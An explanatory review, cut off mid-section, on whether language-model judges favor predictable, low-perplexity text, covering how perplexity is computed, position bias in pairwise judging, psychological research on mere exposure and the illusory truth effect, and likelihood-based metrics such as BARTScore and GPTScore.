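# Do language models judge predictable text more favorably? Perplexity, fluency and bias in model judgments

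## Perplexity, model judges and the claim that predictable text wins

A language model estimates the probability of each possible continuation of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use these estimates to build their answers one small piece at a time. Developers and researchers also use language models as judges. A model judge gives a text a score or picks the better of two texts.

One hypothesis is that language model judges favor text they can easily predict, beyond what its merit warrants. Psychologists describe a similar tendency in people, who tend to like and believe what they process easily. The hypothesis about judges became well known through *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025), which found that several judges favored predictable chatbot answers more strongly than human raters did. Testing the hypothesis requires a measure of predictability,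 usually perplexity.

### Measuring predictability

A language model processes text in chunks called tokens. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give the example of a sentence about the water of Walden Pond that stops after "beautifully". The next word is likely to be "blue" or "clear", but not "refrigerator".

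To measure a text that already exists, a researcher feeds it to the model token by token and records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The negative logarithm of that probability is the token's surprise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat: a token with probability 1 carries 0 nats, one with probability 0.5 carries 0.69, and one with probability 0.1 carries 2.30. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise. In the form that Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* gives, with each token conditioned on those before it, the formula is

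PPL = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i | tokens before i) )

where N is the number of tokens.

If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1, the probability of the whole text is their product, 0.01. The four surprises (0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30) add up to 4.61 nats, half of which comes from the last token. The average is 1.15 nats per token, so the perplexity is exp(1.15), or about 3.2. Singh (2023), in *N-Grams and Language Models*, writes perplexity as the Nth root of the inverse probability, here the fourth root of 100, and interprets it as a weighted average branching factor. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among three equally likely tokens at every step.

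Some papers report perplexity, while others report the average surprise per token, called log-perplexity, negative log-likelihood or cross-entropy loss. Texts rank in the same order on both measures, but the gaps between them differ. An increase from 1 to 2 nats per token raises perplexity from 2.7 to 7.4, while an increase from 3 to 4 raises it from 20 to 55. If a study sorts pairs of texts by the raw difference in perplexity, pairs with the least predictable texts therefore tend to rank much higher than they would by the difference in log-perplexity.

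Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, also proposed perplexity as a common measure of AI developers' progress, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for Anthropic with the company's own curve. This use compares how well different models predict the same text, whereas research on judges compares how well one model predicts different texts. Kaplan notes that the measure applies to raw pretrained models, before reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Most judges have had that later training, which can change which texts a model predicts well.

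### Choices that change the number

A text's perplexity depends on the model used to compute it. To test whether a judge favors text that is familiar to it, researchers would ideally compute perplexity with the judge itself, but this is often impossible. Wataoka and colleagues left GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo out of their perplexity analysis because they could not obtain the values. Researchers can use another model instead, but this tests whether the judge favors text that is predictable in general rather than text that is familiar to that judge. Using the model that wrote the text creates a different problem, because a model usually assigns low perplexity to its own samples.

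Perplexity scores from different models are not on the same scale either. *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (2025) warns against comparing them directly because they depend so strongly on training data. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) adds that they also depend on the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. In the example above, if another model cut the same text into three tokens and still gave the whole text a probability of 0.01, its perplexity would be 4.6 instead of 3.2. A careful study with several judges therefore compares the differences between texts within each judge, not absolute scores across judges.

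A judge normally sees the question along with the answer, and an answer is much easier to predict once the question is known. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, initially scored short stories without their writing prompts. The first tokens of any text are hard to predict because the model doesn't yet know what the text is about, and a short text has few later tokens to bring the average down. One model had answered a story prompt with the single word "Silence", which scored 6.2 nats per token on its own, a perplexity of nearly 500. Nik Khah and Bahreini then put the prompt before every story and averaged surprise over the story's tokens only. This removes most of the extra surprise at the start, though short texts can still score high for lack of context. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, report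 a perplexity of 50.31 for the well-formed sentence "What is the sound of the carrot?", which they attribute to both its brevity and its odd use of "carrot".

Averaging can also hide a serious error. In a text of 1,000 tokens, one token with a probability of 0.001 adds only 0.007 nats to the average, even if that token is a wrong date or sign that ruins the answer. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved an extreme version of this for a task in which a model must copy a string of bits. If a common type of transformer (the usual design of language models) copies arbitrarily long stretches of some string with complete certainty, there are other strings that it copies wrongly even as its log-perplexity on them approaches zero. A text can therefore have low perplexity and still be wrong, and a judge that gives weight to the one wrong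 token will reach a different verdict from one based on the average.

### How a judge reaches a verdict

In the simplest arrangement, the judge scores one text at a time. Macocco and colleagues gave the 32-billion-parameter model OLMo2-32B a sentence fragment and asked it to rate the fragment's fluency as 0, 1 or 2, with a one-line description of each score. They asked for the score first and the explanation afterwards. Scores given in this order agreed better with human raters than scores given after an explanation, and the number of tokens per judgment fell from about 150 to 10.

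Pairwise judging puts two texts in front of the model, labeled A and B, and asks which is better. The researcher can take the letter that the model writes, but the probabilities behind the letter carry more information. Wataoka and colleagues had each judge write an explanation and then a verdict in brackets, read off the probabilities of "A" and "B" at the point where the letter was due, and rescaled them:

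score of A = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.54 and "B" 0.36, with the rest on other tokens, text A scores 0.54/0.90 = 0.60. Nik Khah and Bahreini did not ask the judge for an explanation. Their prompt ends just before the letter, so the judge only has to predict the next token, and even a raw pretrained model that cannot follow instructions can be used. Saying that a judge "prefers" a text means that it gives that text's letter the higher probability.

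These probabilities depend heavily on which text comes first, an effect known as position bias. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three small models on 1,120 pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders. The verdict depended on the order for 76.2% of pairs with Llama3-8B, 44.4% with Qwen3-4B and 25.3% with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. Position bias still varies a great deal among newer models. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used machine-written summaries, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no position bias. Claude-Haiku-4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 pairs, choosing the second text shown both times on 794 of them and the first both times on one.

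The direction of position bias can depend on the layout of the prompt as much as on the judge. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian, all cut to similar length. When the judges had to choose a winner, they picked the same slot in both orders on 24% to 53% of pairs. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, they favored the slot next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, favored the first summary when the article came before the pair and the second when it came after. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges rely on position when they find little difference in quality. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also describes the bias as strongest when the quality gap is small. This matters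 for testing whether judges favor predictable text, because a clean test needs closely matched texts.

The standard correction for position bias is to run each comparison twice, with the order swapped, and average the scores. If a judge gives a text 0.70 in slot A and 0.50 in slot B, the text's score is 0.60, and the bias toward slot A averages out. A judge that went by position alone, giving 0.80 to whichever text came first, would score both texts 0.50. Swapping works less well when the position bias is very strong. A judge that would otherwise give the better text 0.60 might give it 0.92 in the favored slot and 0.17 in the other. The average, 0.54, understates the real preference, so an experiment on such a judge could miss a moderate preference for predictable text.

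*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a stricter rule, which accepts a verdict only if both orders agree and otherwise records a tie. The judge can also be allowed to declare a tie itself, but Zarei and colleagues found that offering "Equal" as an answer did not reliably reduce order-dependence. It rose in six of eight settings when the judges gave an overall preference. It fell by 44% to 65% when the judges rated each criterion separately, had the "Equal" option and wrote an analysis before choosing. Much of that reduction came from consistent ties, and under this protocol the judges named the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29% of comparisons. Scoring one text at a time does not avoid position bias either. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores also biases the judge.

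Model judges now do a large share of routine evaluation. Public leaderboards use their verdicts to rank chatbots. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) describes pairwise judging as a standard way to assess generated text, but warns that results depend on the judge, the prompt and the form of the verdict. Researchers rely on model judges most where no answer key exists, as with summaries, open-ended conversation and fiction. Some developers also train models on a judge's preferences, and those models would then learn any preference the judge has for predictable text.

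### Four claims

"Predictable text wins" can mean several things, and they need different evidence.

On the weakest reading, the claim is only that the texts judges favor tend to have lower perplexity. A researcher can establish this association with just a set of verdicts and a perplexity for each text. We would expect some association, because garbled text is both surprising and bad, and a good judge ought to mark it down.

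The excess claim is that judges favor predictable text more than its quality warrants. Testing it requires a measure of quality that does not come from the judge, usually human ratings of the same texts. If people choose the more predictable answer 60% of the time and a judge chooses it 75% of the time, the excess is 15 percentage points. Wataoka and colleagues made this kind of comparison. Human raters may also favor familiar text, in which case the gap understates the judge's bias. An excess could also come from something other than predictability. A judge that overrates long answers will seem to overrate predictable ones if long answers happen to be predictable.

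To show that predictability itself causes a judge to favor a text, researchers have to separate it from the text's other properties. They can compare texts that differ in perplexity but match in quality, length and style, or adjust for those other properties statistically, but both methods account only for the properties they measure. The direct test is to change a text's predictability and nothing else, which is difficult. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried it with stories by raising the sampling temperature, which governs how often a model picks unlikely tokens, from 1.0 to 1.3. The stories became less predictable by 0.77 nats per token, but they also became less coherent. In four pairs that the two researchers rated blind for coherence, the stories generated at 1.0 all scored 5 out of 5, and those generated at 1.3 scored 2, 3, 4 and 4. A judge would therefore have been right to prefer the more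 predictable stories. Researchers could also leave the text unchanged and train the judge further, so that the same words become more familiar to it, though such training may teach the judge other things as well.

The most specific claim is that a judge's activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads, contain a signal of familiarity that influences its verdict. A probe, a simple classifier fitted to the activations, can show that this information is present but not that the verdict depends on it, since a model holds a great deal of information that plays no part in any given answer. To test whether the verdict depends on the signal, researchers have to intervene, for example by steering, which adds a vector to the activations to see whether the verdict changes. They must then check that the vector did not also change the model's assessment of quality. Predictability could still cause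 more favorable verdicts without any single familiarity signal, if many small habits add up to a preference for predictable text.

### What else could produce the pattern

The most obvious alternative explanation is that model judges favor predictable text because it is better. Language models train on an enormous amount of competent prose, so they predict it well, and they often assign low probability to mistakes of grammar or logic. Nik Khah and Bahreini read eight pairs of stories blind and judged the more predictable story better in six.

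Differences in length can create an association between low perplexity and favorable judgments. Before Zarei and colleagues equalized the length of their summaries, the longer one won 74% of the comparisons that had a clear winner, although the average gap was only 13 or 14 words. Afterwards the figure was 57%. Longer texts also tend to have lower perplexity when a researcher scores them without the prompt, for the same reason that "Silence" had such high perplexity. A judge that favors longer texts would therefore appear to favor predictable ones.

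Style is harder to remove. Modern chatbots share a style, including lists, disclaimers and tidy openings, that their training made both common and highly rated. A judge may favor this style because it was trained to treat it as a sign of a good answer, and the low perplexity may be a by-product. Wataoka and colleagues examined cases in which GPT-4 chose its own answer over one that people preferred, and they often found no factual difference between the two. In one case, GPT-4 had prefaced a list of blue items with a note that it could not see physical objects. They suggest that when two answers are close in quality, an advanced judge may choose the one that better fits its own policies.

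A judge's own output is on average more predictable to it than other models' output, so a preference for its own text and a preference for predictable text would produce many of the same verdicts. The judge may recognize its own writing and favor it for that reason, in which case low perplexity is only a sign that the judge wrote the text. Or it may favor predictable text from any source, which would lead it to prefer its own text without recognizing it.

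A last alternative explanation is that the judge does not understand the text well enough to assess it. Wataoka and colleagues observe that high-perplexity texts probably come from areas that were rare in the model's training data and that it does not fully understand. A judge may therefore give a specialist's answer a low score because it cannot follow the argument. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites several studies in which judges gave lower scores to texts in languages with little training data, where poor comprehension and low familiarity occur together. Both problems are unfair to the author, but a more knowledgeable judge would fix poor comprehension and might still favor familiar text.

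### Three things called fluency

Much of the confusion in this area comes from the word "fluent". In linguistics and in scoring rubrics, a fluent text has well-formed, natural sentences. Researchers often use low perplexity as an easily computed test of this. *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (2025), for instance, scores generated abstracts with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and takes lower perplexity to mean more fluent and natural text.

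Macocco and colleagues checked that assumption on text from models that they had pushed toward a given topic by prompting, further training or steering. Across 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between average perplexity and a judge's average fluency rating was zero. Repetitive text can be predictable but read badly. A string that repeats "Carrots are carrot" had a perplexity of 4.29, lower than the 5.15 of two plain, correct sentences about carrots as a source of vitamin A. Some of the trained models also wrote ornate sentences that had high perplexity but read well. Perplexity and fluency may be more closely related in ordinary prose, since steering produced many broken, looping texts. The share of distinct words in a text, a much cruder statistic, had a correlation of 0.81 with rated fluency.

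In psychology, processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in a stimulus, together with the feeling of that ease. It can come from a clear typeface as readily as from familiar wording. A standard transformer has no obvious counterpart, because it does the same amount of computation for likely and unlikely tokens. Low perplexity means that the model assigned the text high probability, but not that the text took less computation to process.

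## How ease of processing sways human judgment

Psychologists have studied processing fluency mostly by repeating faces, words or claims, which are usually easier to process the second time. People in these experiments came to like what they had encountered before and to believe claims they had already read. The hypothesis about model judges draws on this work, so it matters how large the effects are, when they disappear and whether ease of processing explains them.

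### Exposure and liking

*Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (Zajonc, 1968) proposed that repeated exposure to a stimulus is enough to improve a person's attitude toward it. Exposure was "mere" if the person could perceive the stimulus but received no reward or argument in its favor.

Zajonc's first evidence was correlational. One hundred students chose the more favorable word in each of 154 pairs of opposites, such as "good" and "bad". In 126 of the pairs, the word most students chose was also the more common one in print. Across 555 adjectives that describe people, likability correlated at 0.83 with the logarithm of word frequency.

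This is close to a result about perplexity. A language model could assign each word a probability based only on how common it is. In the count of about 4.5 million words that Zajonc used, "good" appeared 5,122 times and "bad" 1,001 times, so their surprisals under this model would be 6.8 and 8.4 nats. A word's surprisal here is a constant minus the logarithm of its frequency, so the more likable adjectives were also the more predictable ones.

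Correlations like these don't show which thing causes the other. Zajonc noted that people may grow many roses because they like roses, or like roses because so many are growing. He therefore ran experiments that controlled the number of exposures. In one, 72 people looked at cards with seven-letter nonsense words, each for about two seconds, and repeated the words after the experimenter. Each person saw two words once, two words twice, and others 5, 10 or 25 times. The experimenter then said that the words were Turkish adjectives and asked people to guess whether each meant something good or bad, on a scale from 0 (bad) to 6 (good). The list included two words that the person had never seen.

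Zajonc varied which words each person saw often, so a word that some people saw 25 times was new to others. Some words sounded better than others, but this could not have caused the effect of exposure.

People might still have preferred the frequent words because they had become easier to say. Zajonc therefore repeated the experiment with Chinese-like characters, which people only looked at. He then used yearbook photographs of men, and people rated how much they might like each man.

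| Stimulus | Mean rating if never shown | Mean rating after 25 exposures | Items rated higher after more exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense words | 2.56 | 3.61 | 12 of 12 |
| Chinese-like characters | 2.67 | 3.78 | 11 of 12 |
| Photographs | 2.79 | 3.61 | 9 of 12 |

Ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from 1 exposure to 2 raised them about as much as going from 10 to 20. Further exposure should therefore have little effect on ratings of things people already know well. Ten more exposures raise the logarithm by 2.4 for a word seen once, but by only 0.01 for a word seen 1,000 times. Zajonc used this to explain why Amster and Glasman had found no effect with ordinary English words in 1966.

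Zajonc attributed the liking to fading wariness rather than to ease. He proposed that a new stimulus makes an animal or person wary, and that the wariness fades when nothing bad follows. In a further experiment, with usable data from 14 people, the skin's electrical response to a nonsense word weakened with repetition and leveled off after seven or eight exposures. The founding experiments on mere exposure could therefore be explained without processing fluency.

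Zajonc also warned that the logarithmic pattern might break down at high exposure, and later research supported this. Across 268 exposure curves from 81 articles, liking rose at first and then fell, in an inverted U. This shape was typical of visual stimuli but not of sounds. Exposure also has a larger effect when a session mixes many stimuli than when each appears alone, which is hard to explain if only the absolute number of exposures matters. *The uncanny valley of familiarly unfamiliar voices* describes difficulties in replicating the exposure effect with voices, in studies of 238 and 88 students.

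### Repetition and belief

Repetition can also affect what people believe. In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) asked students to rate how confident they were that each of 60 claims was true or false. The claims, on subjects such as politics, sports and the arts, all sounded plausible, but most students were unlikely to know whether they were true. The students gave ratings three times, two weeks apart, and some of the claims appeared every time. Students became more confident that the repeated claims were true, whether or not they were, while ratings of the other claims did not change.

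The researchers repeated true and false statements alike, so repetition was not evidence of truth in this experiment. Psychologists therefore call the effect an illusion, even though repetition may be informative elsewhere.

Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010), in *The truth about the truth*, distinguished two ways to measure how much repetition makes a statement seem true. Suppose people give a statement an average truth rating of 4.0 the first time they see it and 4.5 the second time, when they rate new statements at 4.2. The statement's rating rose by 0.5, but it is only 0.3 higher than the rating for new statements. The comparison with new statements is closer to what a judge does when choosing between a familiar text and an unfamiliar one. On that measure, they found a pooled effect of 0.49 standard deviations.

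A much larger analysis found a smaller effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 366 effects from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. It corrected for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, which can happen when small studies with null results go unpublished. The corrected effect was 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). If ratings of repeated and new statements follow normal curves with equal spread, a randomly chosen repeated statement would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

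The size of the effect varies widely around this average from study to study. Ye and colleagues traced some of the variation to the type of statement, how long people first saw it, the instructions they received, and whether anything indicated that it was true or false. Researchers can now examine such differences trial by trial in the Truth Effect Database. *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)* (2026) reports that the database initially contained data from 59 studies with 12,249 participants.

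Most experiments repeat trivia word for word within a single session, and nearly all the research comes from Western universities. These experiments are good evidence that people find a repeated sentence more believable, but much weaker evidence about the texts that model judges usually assess, such as summaries, stories and long answers. Familiarity in those texts comes from a typical style rather than exact repetition.

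### Ease without repetition

Repeating a claim does more than make it easier to process. Someone may remember having seen the claim and treat that as support for it, especially if they have forgotten that they saw it in the same experiment. Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011) separate this part of the truth effect from the part that does not depend on referring to an earlier source. Processing fluency is supposed to explain only the second part. To isolate the effect of ease, researchers have to vary it without repeating anything.

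Reber, Winkielman and Schwarz (1998), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on affective judgments*, varied how easily people could process what they saw and measured how much they liked it. People found pictures prettier after briefly seeing a matching image than after a non-matching one, found figures prettier when they contrasted more with their background, and liked stimuli more when they stayed on the screen longer.

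*Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999) reports the best-known experiment on how ease of processing affects judgments of truth. In it, 229 undergraduates judged whether 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", were true. Half the statements were about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. The text appeared on a white background in either highly visible colors (blue and red) or moderately visible ones (green, yellow and light blue). The students judged the moderately visible statements true at about the rate expected by chance, and the highly visible ones significantly more often.

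The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations, though the result is often cited as proof that ease creates belief. On the same assumptions as before, an easy statement would be judged truer than a hard one about 54% of the time. The effect has also been hard to reproduce. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online experiments in which statements appeared in high or low contrast. They also tested whether a sudden change in ease matters more than its level, so that a clear statement seems especially true after several faint ones.

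Neither the contrast nor the change affected judgments of truth, even though people read the high-contrast statements faster, which showed that they were easier to process. Aktepe and Heck combined their results with those of earlier studies and concluded that the effect of contrast may be less robust than researchers had thought. Faster processing evidently does not guarantee a more favorable judgment. The evidence for the illusory truth effect itself is much stronger than the evidence that ease alone produces it.

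Clear print is only one source of ease. Schwarz (2020) distinguishes perceptual fluency, which depends on factors such as how long a stimulus remains visible, from the ease of understanding what it means. Perplexity resembles ease of understanding more than clarity of print, so a failure to find an effect with colored text does not settle whether predictable wording would influence people.

### From a feeling of ease to a verdict

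Newman, Garry and Unkelbach give the example of deciding whether the liquid metal in a thermometer is magnesium. People first search their memory, perhaps for a list of liquid metals or an image of a chemistry teacher, and probably look for evidence that the claim is true. If they remember nothing that settles the question, they may rely on a feeling.

Schwarz (2018), in *Of Fluency, Beauty, and Truth*, describes ease of processing as a stand-in for more demanding analysis. Familiar material is usually easier to process, so a person can use ease to estimate whether they have seen something before, how common it is or how many people share an opinion. But ease does not indicate its own cause. A statement may be easy to process because it fits what the reader knows, because the reader saw it ten minutes ago or because the print is clear.

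A reader judging whether a statement is true may take ease from any of these causes as a sign of truth, and the same person judging whether a picture is attractive may take ease as a sign of beauty. Psychologists call it misattribution when a person attributes the feeling to the thing they are judging, though some of it came from elsewhere.

The account also explains why people sometimes resist the effect. A reader who notices that a statement is in unusually clear print can attribute its ease to the print instead of its truth, and so discount the feeling. But people can do this only when they notice the source of the ease and consider it irrelevant to whether the statement is true. Someone who remembers reading a claim in a trustworthy newspaper would have reason to count the memory in its favor.

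Telling people to attend to accuracy when they first read the statements can remove the illusory truth effect, perhaps because they store a judgment they can use later. This protection is incomplete, since Hasher and colleagues asked for truth ratings from the first session onward and the ratings of repeated statements still rose.

Several experiments test whether people must experience ease of processing for it to affect their judgments. Mattavelli, Corneille and Unkelbach compared repeating statements with only telling people that statements had been repeated. Across two experiments with 468 participants in total, actual repetition affected judged truth more. Beliefs about repetition therefore cannot explain the whole effect, but the experiments do not show that ease of processing explains the rest.

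*Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* (2026) used response times to separate the components of the illusory truth effect. Its diffusion model assumes that people accumulate evidence until it reaches a boundary for "true" or "false". Repetition could shift the starting point toward "true", which is a response bias, or make evidence for "true" accumulate faster. People read repeated items more quickly. When the analysis covered only the time taken to answer after reading, a response bias was detected but faster accumulation was not. When it included reading time, both were detected. Easier reading and a readiness to answer "true" therefore both contribute to the effect.

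Perceptual fluency may not explain the mere exposure effect, in which people come to like things they see repeatedly. In the six experiments of *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli*, people repeatedly saw letters, made-up words and abstract images, and came to like them more when they also rehearsed them mentally. The paper argues that the most widely accepted explanation of the effect, perceptual fluency and misattribution, cannot account for this result.

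### What knowledge protects against

Repetition can make a false statement seem truer even to people who know the correct answer. Brashier, Fazio and colleagues (2015) report this effect, which they call knowledge neglect, in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*. They tested it with statements that contradicted what people knew, such as the claim that the Atlantic is the largest ocean on Earth. They estimated knowledge from general norms and also tested each participant's knowledge after the experiment. Psychologists had long assumed that repetition has this effect only when people don't know the answer.

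They also compared two models of how knowledge and ease combine. In one, people consult their knowledge first and turn to ease only if they find nothing. In the other, ease can decide the matter before people use what they know. Let K be the probability of retrieving the relevant knowledge, F the probability of answering "true" because of ease, and G the probability of guessing "true". For a false statement, the models give:

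Knowledge first: p("true") = (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

Ease first: p("true") = F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

Suppose people judging a false statement retrieve the relevant knowledge 90% of the time and otherwise guess "true" half the time. Suppose also that repetition raises F, the chance that they answer "true" because the statement is easy to process, from 0 to 0.2. The share of "true" answers then rises from 5% to 6% if knowledge comes first, but from 5% to 24% if ease does. When people know nothing about the statement, the share rises from 50% to 60% either way. A false statement about something people know well is therefore the best test of which comes first.

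Brashier and colleagues found that the ease-first model fitted their data better than the knowledge-first model. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) challenged that comparison. In the original knowledge-first model, F and G affect the answers only through the expression in square brackets. An F of 0.2 with a G of 0.5 gives 0.6, and so does an F of 0.5 with a G of 0.2, so the data cannot determine both values. The paper removed this redundancy and allowed people to retrieve knowledge less often for false statements than for true ones. With these changes, neither approach fitted clearly better across seven existing data sets.

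The paper also reported an experiment with 198 people designed to distinguish between the models. Participants rated how interesting some statements were, then judged the truth of those statements and new ones. Repetition raised belief by 0.37 standard deviations for true statements, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for obviously implausible falsehoods. The revised knowledge-first model fitted these results well, and the ease-first model fitted them poorly.

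In a second experiment, 126 students saw a helpful or irrelevant hint before each statement. For example, one helpful hint, shown before a claim about which aircraft has no engine, was that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not. Helpful hints made people much better at telling true statements from false ones, but did not reduce the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fitted the data better than its rival, though this time it too differed significantly from the data.

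These experiments suggest that knowledge weakens the illusory truth effect but does not eliminate it. Repetition made even obviously false statements slightly more believable. The argument that ease of processing overrides knowledge is less secure than it was in 2015, because it rested partly on a comparison with a poorly specified model.

### Ease as a learned clue to truth

Relying on ease of processing to judge truth may be reasonable. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, proposed that people do so because they have learned that easy statements are more often true. This might hold partly because there are many ways to get a fact wrong and only one way to get it right. If several people misname the capital of Chile, they may name different cities, while everyone who gets it right names Santiago, so people hear the true claim most often. The relationship fails when many sources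 repeat the same falsehood, as with a popular myth or a successful advertisement.

The more strongly ease of processing correlates with truth, the more weight it deserves. Suppose half of all claims are true, and a person finds 60% of the true claims and 40% of the false ones easy to process. An easy claim then has a 60% chance of being true, because 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.60. Someone with no better information should lean toward believing it, but would be wrong to treat the chance as 90% or to let ease outweigh good evidence that the claim is false.

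If people learn to use ease in this way, they should also be able to learn the opposite. Unkelbach first reproduced the truth effect by manipulating ease directly, then gave people a learning phase in which ease went with falsehood. Afterwards the truth effect reversed. In another experiment, people learned from color contrast that ease went with falsehood, then applied this to statements that were easy to process because they had seen them before. These results strongly support the idea that the meaning of ease depends on experience, because a fixed preference for what is easy would not reverse.

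Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, later found limits to such learning. They also taught people to associate ease with falsehood, but people learned this less readily from repeated statements than from color contrast, and those who learned it from color contrast did not apply it to repeated statements. This conflicts with the transfer that Unkelbach reported. Perhaps one session cannot easily undo a lifetime in which repeated statements were usually true, or people may believe repeated statements for reasons that have little to do with ease.

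If people learn from experience to associate ease of processing with truth, they could do so early. Fazio and Sherry (2020), in *The Effect of Repetition on Truth Judgments Across Development*, tested 24 five-year-olds, 24 ten-year-olds and 32 adults. They reasoned that if people pick up the link without deliberate reflection, even the youngest children should show it, and the children did judge repeated statements truer. The effect therefore probably doesn't require sophisticated reasoning about one's own thoughts, but the study can't rule out that the tendency exists before any such learning.

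### How far the comparison with models goes

Perplexity is somewhat related to how easily people read, since they take longer to read words to which a language model assigns low probability. But the model does no less computation for an expected token than for a surprising one, so this relationship doesn't show that predictable text is easier for the model to process. A judge that writes out its reasoning may do more computation on a difficult text by producing more tokens, but a judge that answers with a single letter cannot.

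A text's low perplexity also does not mean that the judge model has access to that information. The model would have to compare its prediction at one position with the token that came next, then carry the result forward to its verdict. Training might produce such a mechanism, but the model's design does not require one. In the human account, people misinterpret a feeling of ease, whereas a model could favor predictable text without feeling anything. Perplexity is therefore a possible, but not established, counterpart to processing fluency.

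Some human experiments cannot be repeated directly on language models. The Osorno experiment, for example, depends on the color of the print, which is lost when a model receives text as tokens. Other experiments can be adapted, and researchers have repeated statements to models to test whether they then rate them as truer. A similar result would not show that the mechanism is similar, because the human effect itself seems to combine easier reading, response bias and memory of the source.

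People can come to like something less after too much exposure to it, so a model judge that resembled people might favor moderately predictable text over both strange and highly repetitive text. Fitting a straight line between perplexity and scores could miss this pattern. Familiarity also tends to affect people's judgments more when familiar and unfamiliar items appear together. By analogy, a model's preference for predictable text might be clearer when it compares two texts than when it scores each alone.

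The learned-clue account applies to language models more naturally than misattribution does, because it doesn't require a feeling of ease. If predictable answers in a judge's training were usually better, the judge could learn to use predictability, or features that go with it, as a sign of quality. It could also learn this from preference data that reflects human annotators' own taste for familiar text. Where predictability does go with quality, relying on it would be partly justified, and would become a bias only if the judge gave it more weight than it deserved. One could test this, as Unkelbach's reversal suggests, by training one copy of a judge on examples in which the more predictable answer is better and another on examples in which it is worse, then comparing their verdicts on new pairs of equal quality.

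## Likelihood as a quality score, and the first tests of likelihood bias

Before it became common to ask language models to judge text, some researchers scored a text by the probability a model assigned to it. These metrics favored predictable text by design. How well they worked indicates how closely predictability is related to quality, and so how much of a judge's preference for predictable text would be a mistake.

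### Probability as a grade

Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, graded texts with BART, a model that learns to turn one text into another. They reasoned that a good summary should be easy to generate from its article, so BART should give it a high probability once it has the article as input. The score is a weighted sum over the tokens of the text:

BARTScore = Σ w(i) × log p(token i | tokens before i, source)

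In practice, Yuan and colleagues gave every token the same weight. *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (2022) writes the score as an average per token, so it equals the negative log-perplexity of the text given the source. Whether the score is a sum or an average matters when texts vary in length, because each extra token lowers the sum but not necessarily the average.

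The source can also be a reference answer written by a person. Running the calculation backwards, from the machine's text to the reference, tests whether the machine's text covers the reference's content. Across translation, summarization and turning structured data into text, BARTScore agreed with human ratings better than the leading earlier metrics in 16 of 22 test settings.

Fu, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *GPTScore*, added the grading criterion to the prompt. To grade a summary for fluency, for example, they computed the probability a model gave it after an instruction to generate a fluent and grammatical summary. They tested 19 models, with 80 million to 175 billion parameters, on 37 datasets, and found that such instructions made the scores more reliable. A version of GPT-3 tuned on human feedback did worse in most settings than an earlier version of the same size, perhaps because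 the tuning had shifted the model's probabilities away from ordinary human writing.

Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) summarize the intuition behind using probability to score quality in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*. If a model has learned mainly from human writing, the text to which it assigns high probability should resemble human writing, and people should rate it well. Measuring a summary's probability given its source article also ties the score to content, since a summary that names the wrong city should then be improbable.

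A one-word difference can lead such a metric to score the worse translation higher. *ContrastScore* (Wang, Larionov and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Chinese question about where to find a product's anti-counterfeiting mark. Two translations differed only in their last word, and human raters preferred the one ending in "logo" to the one ending in "product". The model Qwen 3B gave "logo" a probability of 0.0005 and "product" 0.0028, so the worse translation got the higher score.

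These metrics also favored systems that shared their base model. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) found this bias to be strong in metrics built on BART and on T5, a similar model, so the ranking of systems could depend on which model scored them. *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (2023) adds that the higher-scored text was not necessarily better.

### Text that is too probable

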